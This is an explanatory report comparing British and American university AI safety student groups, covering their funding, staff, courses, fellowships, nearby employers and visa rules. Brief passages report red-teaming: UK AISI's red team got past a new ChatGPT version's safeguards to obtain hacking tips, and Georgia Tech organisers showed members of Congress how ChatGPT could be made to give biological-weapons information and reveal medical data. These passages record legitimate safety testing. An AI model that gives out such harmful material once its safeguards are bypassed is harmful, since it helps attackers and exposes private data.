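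Students are more likely to get into LISA through a programme or an event. LASR Labs' teams work there, and so did Pivotal's fellows from 9 February to 10 April 2026, according to Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. A Stanford student on a summer fellowship with Oxford's governance initiative spent most of it at LISA and, in Stanford FSI's *On Governing Frontier AI Models*, praised the centre's careers fair and evening talks on technical safety. Students at UCL or King's can reach an evening talk by Tube, whereas a student in Durham would need to take a train and probably stay overnight.

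Arcadia Impact has done more for beginners. It began as the London EA Hub and, by January 2024, was supporting effective altruism groups at Imperial, UCL, King's and LSE by mentoring their organisers and running retreats. It also ran Safe AI London, for people looking for careers in AI safety. Arcadia Impact said then that its events were for students and young professionals new to AI safety, while LISA was more for people already doing research. The two had no official connection, but Safe AI London's *Hackathon* later advertised a weekend for designing AI safety start-ups, with the opening talk at LISA.

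London's groups needed this support because, as Arcadia observed, they had lacked consistent organisers compared with those at similar universities. More than 200 people had applied to the four groups' reading groups in a little over a year, or only about two for every thousand of the more than 114,000 students at their universities. Arcadia also ran an office in central London, which recorded over 2,800 visits and 21,000 hours of use in eight and a half months. The average visit lasted about seven and a half hours, which suggests that people mostly came to work for the day rather than to stop by between lectures.

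Arcadia still exists, and became a registered charity in February 2025. Its purposes, as listed in the Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact*, include educating the public about catastrophic risk, particularly from AI, and providing free or cheap office space. But its recent work seems to be mainly for people who have finished an introductory course. Arcadia presents LASR Labs as one of its projects, and its 2026 governance programme was selective and open to applicants worldwide. There is no clear evidence that Arcadia, or anyone else, still coordinates student groups across London. A student hoping to start a group could ask Arcadia whether it still mentors organisers and look for partners at the other three universities, since four people from four campuses are enough for a reading group.

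## How the British groups differ from the American ones

The leading American groups began at about the same time as those in Oxford and Cambridge, teach much of the same material and get money from the same funder. British and American groups differ mainly in who runs them, how closely professors work with them, and which government their members can realistically join.

Three American groups publish enough about themselves to compare with the British ones. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) are both in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They share a parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), according to MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*. The third group is at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, far from the main AI companies. As in Britain, most of the information comes from the groups and their funder. In the table, "no figure" means the group doesn't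 seem to have published one.

| | CAISH | OAISI | MIT | Harvard | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Hosted by Meridian Impact CIC | Independent; legal status unclear | Recognised student group under CBAI | Student group under CBAI | Student group; legal status unclear |
| Paid staff | Two full-time in early 2025, seeking a third | Programme manager | No figure | No figure | Entirely student-run |
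| Known grants | £298,384, or perhaps £463,268 in all | £23,575 | $1,170,000, shared with Harvard | $1,170,000, shared with MIT | No figure |
| Introductory course | Six weeks, 18–30 hours | Six weeks, 12 hours | Eight weeks, 16 hours | One semester; no figure for hours | Six weeks; no figure for hours |
| Other programmes | MARS, paper discussions | ARBOx, researcher dinners | CAMBRIA bootcamp, research discussions | Policy course, weekend workshops with MIT | Policy course, projects, short workshops |
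| Level of study | No figure | No figure | Undergraduate and graduate; no figure | Undergraduate to postdoc; no figure | 41% undergraduate, 31% master's, 12% doctoral, 16% non-students |
| Links to faculty | Informal | Uses department rooms | Faculty adviser | Conference with a Harvard centre | Several faculty advisers |

Georgia Tech's organisers publish by far the fullest figures. In its retrospective on 2025–26, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported 359 applications for its introductory courses and about 169 acceptances. The percentages in the table are based on these figures. It also reported that technical discussion groups shrank to about half their starting size by the end, while policy groups kept about 85 per cent of their members. A British group that counts only sign-ups could be losing members at the same rate without its funders knowing.

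### Staff, money and professors

CAISH is organised much like the two Boston groups. In each city, a larger non-profit handles the office and grants and runs its own programmes. The Boston non-profit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), planned to quadruple its team in 2026, according to its job advert *Workshops and Events Lead*. But MAIA, the MIT group, presents itself as a student club, with a board of seven and nine other organisers, whereas full-time graduates have directed CAISH. A student who wants to decide what a group does would probably have more say at MAIA or OAISI than at CAISH.

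The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has received more than the £164,884 in its original grant record, probably about £463,000 in all. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy changed the amount in its entry for CAISH to £298,384, which it converted to $589,903. That is far too many dollars for £298,384, but it matches the sum of the old and new amounts, £463,268, at roughly the exchange rate in the original record. The second amount was therefore probably an addition to the first.

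Funding varies much more within Britain than between CAISH and the Boston groups. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records $1.17 million for the running costs of the Harvard and MIT groups together. An equal split would give each $585,000, almost exactly CAISH's probable total. The comparison is rough, because neither record gives a period. The Boston groups have also had other grants, including $612,470 from Open Philanthropy for MAIA's running costs and office. CAISH has had roughly 19 times as much as its Oxford counterpart, OAISI, whose grants come to about $30,500. Berkeley's student group, BASIS, falls between them with $227,000, which Good Ventures lists as a grant to the university.

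The American groups have stronger formal ties to professors. MAIA's faculty adviser is the physicist Max Tegmark. According to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, Open Philanthropy gave $140,000 for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence that AISST members planned with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Many American universities expect a student club to name an adviser, so having one may not by itself indicate close ties.

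Organisers of Georgia Tech's group met about eight new professors one to one in 2025–26. The group gained a free conference room, several new research projects, and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to help create a centre for AI safety research. CAISH and OAISI rely more on personal connections, which can end when somebody moves, as David Krueger did. Either group could copy Georgia Tech's approach at little expense.

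### Terms and degrees

Oxford and Cambridge terms have about eight weeks of teaching, and American semesters last around fifteen. One explanation for the differences between the groups is that short, crowded terms push intensive work into the vacations. One programme, ARBOx, provides direct evidence of this. Lester, OAISI's president, wrote that a short course was very important to many participants, and gave the two weeks between New Year and the start of the Oxford term as an example.

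However, CAMBRIA, the bootcamp run by MIT AI Alignment and CBAI, also takes place outside term. Full-time courses clash with lectures in any country. Much like ARBOx, CAMBRIA follows ARENA's curriculum and requires Python and introductory linear algebra. Georgia Tech tried a less intensive version, in which about 40 people worked through ARENA-style material with help on request. Only two of them still work with the group, and the organisers dropped the scheme because they thought such a demanding course needed more contact.

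The length of a group's introductory course doesn't closely match the length of its university's terms. The British courses last six weeks and MIT's lasts eight, but Georgia Tech's also lasts six, although its semester has room for twelve.

Dates matter more to students who want to go abroad, because they may need permission to miss part of their term or the fellowship. ERA's 2026 summer fellowship ended on 11 September, when many American universities had already started teaching. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* advertised research in Berkeley from June to August, but Oxford's summer term usually runs into the second half of June.

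Degree structure may affect the groups, but this is an inference. Most English students choose a subject before they arrive and graduate after three years. Americans usually have four years, choose a main subject later and take courses outside it. The same funder gave Michael Specter $62,000 to update and teach two courses related to existential risk at MIT, which students could presumably take for credit. A history student at Oxford would normally have to learn the same material in the evenings, so a student group may matter more to them. But many of OAISI's organisers have taken joint degrees such as computer science and philosophy, and nobody seems to have shown that early specialisation affects who joins.

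### Nearby employers

Britain's government is an unusually large employer in this field. UK AISI had about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding in 2026, according to The Indian Express. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million that year. The British sum may cover several years, but spread over six years it would still be about $80 million a year.

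UK AISI needs people who can find weaknesses in AI models. Its red team, which simulates attacks, recently got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, which is high for the British public sector but far below the multimillion-dollar packages some gave up at AI companies.

Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, is the other obvious technical employer. Its researchers have attended CAISH's paper discussions as guests and mentored on MARS. London is close enough to Cambridge that someone doing the job can meet students there for an evening and take the train home.

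These employers clearly help with speakers, mentors and jobs, but it is only an inference that they made the British groups different. For UK AISI, both the timing and the syllabus count against that inference. Ministers announced the institute more than a year after CAISH began. The institute mainly tests models, yet ARBOx leaves out ARENA's week on evaluations and spends about half its time on interpretability.

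The locations of the American groups also fit this explanation poorly. MIT and Harvard are on the opposite coast from the San Francisco companies but have two of the best-funded groups. George Washington University is a short walk from the White House, yet it had no student group on AI policy until about autumn 2025, according to *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*. The founder came to the subject through reading and a BlueDot course. Having a student who decides to start a group seems to matter more than having an employer nearby.

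### The older research centres

Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, and Cambridge's CSER is also much older than CAISH. These centres brought people who worried about AI to both cities, and perhaps gave British students an early start.

The British and American student groups started at about the same time. Oxford's began in January 2022 and CAISH that September. The MIT and Georgia Tech groups also started in 2022. In spring 2022, organisers of Stanford's effective altruism group split off a separate group for AI alignment, partly because some members felt there was no room left for other causes, according to *The Tree of Life*. If the British centres had been decisive, Oxford and Cambridge should have had groups years earlier.

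It seems more likely that the British and American groups had a common cause. Effective altruism groups were becoming more interested in AI, and AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course from EA Cambridge rather than CSER, gave them something to teach. In spring 2022, student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Georgia Tech were all running it.

American universities also have centres, including the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Another, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, is led by engineering professors and was seeking industry partners in its *Executive Overview* (2026). The influence of the older British centres on today's student groups is therefore an inference, and it probably explains only a small part of how the British groups differ from the American ones.

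### Openness to outsiders

CAISH is open to professionals, but this doesn't distinguish British groups from American ones. MAIA accepts independent researchers and students from other universities as members if they live near Boston. Anyone can apply for its introductory course, though MIT students get preference. Harvard's group, AISST, also welcomes professionals, especially in summer, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

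At Georgia Tech, 27 of the roughly 169 people accepted were not students. Outsiders were especially common among applicants to the policy course, making up 38 of 94 in autumn 2025. Most people accepted that autumn attended online. The organisers now plan to prioritise in-person groups, which they find easier to keep engaged, so the share of outsiders may fall.

OAISI has narrower aims than any of these groups because it exists mainly for Oxford students, though it has invited visiting researchers to get in touch. The two British groups therefore differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the American ones. CAISH is unusual mainly because it recruits from so far away. MAIA turns down distant members because it can't support them properly, while CAISH pays for MARS participants to fly in for a week and then work remotely.

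### The case that the country hardly matters

The Oxford and MIT groups teach much the same material. At both, the introductory course has required no preparation between meetings, and the bootcamp uses ARENA's exercises and takes place when there are no lectures. Good Ventures' money pays for both offices, and people who do well in either group often go on to Anthropic or Redwood Research.

The groups also exchange syllabuses and mentors. The first course went from Cambridge to America, and BASIS at Berkeley later adapted its policy syllabus from Harvard's. Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research led a small discussion at MIT. According to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026), his colleague James Lucassen offered MARS students an AI control project on when a system should hand a task from an untrusted model to a trusted one. Another MARS project had a mentor from Harvard.

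Even the fellowships look alike. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) ran a nine-week programme in summer 2026 that paid $10,000 and included free housing for people from outside the area, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. ERA is paying £10,000 for ten weeks next winter, without housing. At about $1.33 to the pound, ERA pays £2,500 more than CBAI, but its fellows have to cover ten weeks' rent in Cambridge. In an earlier round, CBAI's fellows shared a workspace with the Harvard and MIT groups, according to its *Apply now CBAI spring research fellowship in AI safety*. ERA's fellows have also worked in the same building as CAISH.

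The funder's cost per fellow seems to differ more. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2025) lists $350,000 for up to 15 fellows, or about £17,500 each. Good Ventures also lists an £809,000 grant to ERA in January 2024, or about £29,000 for each of that year's 28 fellows. But the grants may not cover the same expenses, and either programme may have had other money.

The atmosphere may also differ. Harrison, a Canadian who co-directed CAISH, liked that Cambridge was intensely intellectual without the "deep-rationalist" feel of Berkeley, but added that this sounded too accusatory. Rationalists are a community, strong around San Francisco, that tries to reason more accurately and has long worried about AI. The remark was one person's impression in a job advert, and because it compares Cambridge with Berkeley, it is weaker evidence about groups in Boston or Atlanta.

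The argument that country makes little difference is convincing for teaching and money, where a group's own funding and leadership matter more. It is weaker for careers, because even when groups share a syllabus, each government sets its own rules on who can work for it and who can enter the country.

### People who cross the Atlantic

Several organisers of American groups have come to Cambridge as ERA fellows. The 2024 fellows included Kaivu Hariharan, who was MAIA's strategy director; Misha Gerovitch, who co-led MAIA and its policy programmes; and Carson Ezell, who led policy research at Harvard's AISST. Gerovitch studied how to protect AI data centres against attacks by foreign states. Another fellow, James Zhang, had led Princeton's alignment club.

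The winter 2026 round included three more: Andrew Wei, a lead organiser at Georgia Tech; Matthew Khoriaty, who founded Northwestern's group; and Aditya Mehta, who helped build Berkeley's. None of the 26 biographies ERA published mentions running a British student group. British organisers may have preferred the summer round because the winter one overlaps with term, though Americans also have classes then.

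People from American universities come to Britain for jobs as well as fellowships. Xander Davies, an American in his mid-twenties who studied at Harvard, leads UK AISI's red team, a job he chose over a technology job in San Francisco. Georgia Tech says its group has also placed alumni at UK AISI. In summer 2024, members of AISST went to London and Cambridge, England, as well as San Francisco and Washington.

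CAISH encourages this traffic by recruiting for MARS at American universities. American students who can't afford a summer abroad could still take part, because most of the work is remote.

This movement supports the view that the groups belong to one network. But most of these people had led a group or studied at a famous university, so ordinary members may not be able to move around as easily.

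### Policy students in Whitehall and Washington

Policy students at the American groups seem to get more practice dealing with government. In February 2025 Georgia Tech's organisers showed members of Congress how to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, making it produce information about biological weapons and reveal medical data. They also answered two federal requests for comments on AI strategy. They chose about 12 people and wrote the responses in roughly three weeks, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

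The group has since helped to organise a policy trip to Washington for its most promising members. It lists among its alumni's destinations Georgia's House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute (a conservative think tank) and the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in American government and think tanks. American students can start in state legislatures as well as in Washington, while England has no close equivalent to those legislatures.

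Policy students at MIT go to Harvard's eight-week course, where they discuss how regulators could audit AI systems and whether special hardware could prevent their misuse. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* lists fellowships for law students, including one run by the Institute for Law & AI, whose founders met as students at Harvard Law School. GovAI also held a fellowship in Washington in autumn 2025, according to its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*.

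The British groups are much closer to their government. Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour from London by train, so a student can attend a committee hearing and return the same day. Neither group seems to have made much use of this advantage. The groups' own programmes also have no obvious counterpart to Horizon, so a policy student will probably have to combine several routes.

The Civil Service Fast Stream is the best-known graduate scheme, but it doesn't guarantee a posting that involves AI. Doctoral students can look for policy internships, some of which are in Parliament. UK AISI also employs people from outside computer science. Shannon Yang studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, worked in operations at Anthropic, and was at UK AISI when she became an ERA fellow in winter 2026. But the institute has no regulatory power, so students who want to write or enforce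 rules may also want to consider government departments, regulators and the staff of parliamentary committees.

### What visas and nationality rules allow

Nationality can matter more than skill in government work. Most American federal jobs are open only to citizens, so even a good fellowship won't qualify a British student for them. Think tanks can hire British students if they can sponsor a visa. The British civil service is generally open to British citizens, and to Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, so an Indian student at Oxford may have better prospects in the British government than in the American one. Davies's post shows that UK AISI can hire Americans too, though jobs that need security clearance may require several years of living in Britain.

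International students at British universities can usually work up to 20 hours a week in term and full-time in vacations, so a summer fellowship may suit an undergraduate on a student visa. For master's students, the summer spent on a dissertation often counts as term, which would limit them to 20 hours a week. The rules also forbid self-employment, so anyone on a student visa should ask the university before accepting a stipend.

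After graduating, international students can apply for a Graduate visa, which lets them work without a sponsor. The visa lasts two years for people with a bachelor's or master's degree, but this is due to fall to 18 months for applications made from 1 January 2027.

American rules on work after graduation favour international students with technical degrees over those who studied policy, while the British Graduate visa makes no such distinction. International graduates in America can normally work for 12 months in a job related to their degree, and those with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can apply for 24 months more. A computer scientist could therefore have three years to find a long-term sponsor, while a politics graduate would usually have one.

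British students can't take a paid job on an American programme while visiting as tourists. In summer 2026, MATS offered London as a fallback for people who couldn't get an American visa, and some of its mentors were already in Britain. In Britain, ERA sponsors visas and CAISH covers visa costs for the MARS sprint week. Both governments change their rules often, so applicants should check the official guidance before turning down another offer.
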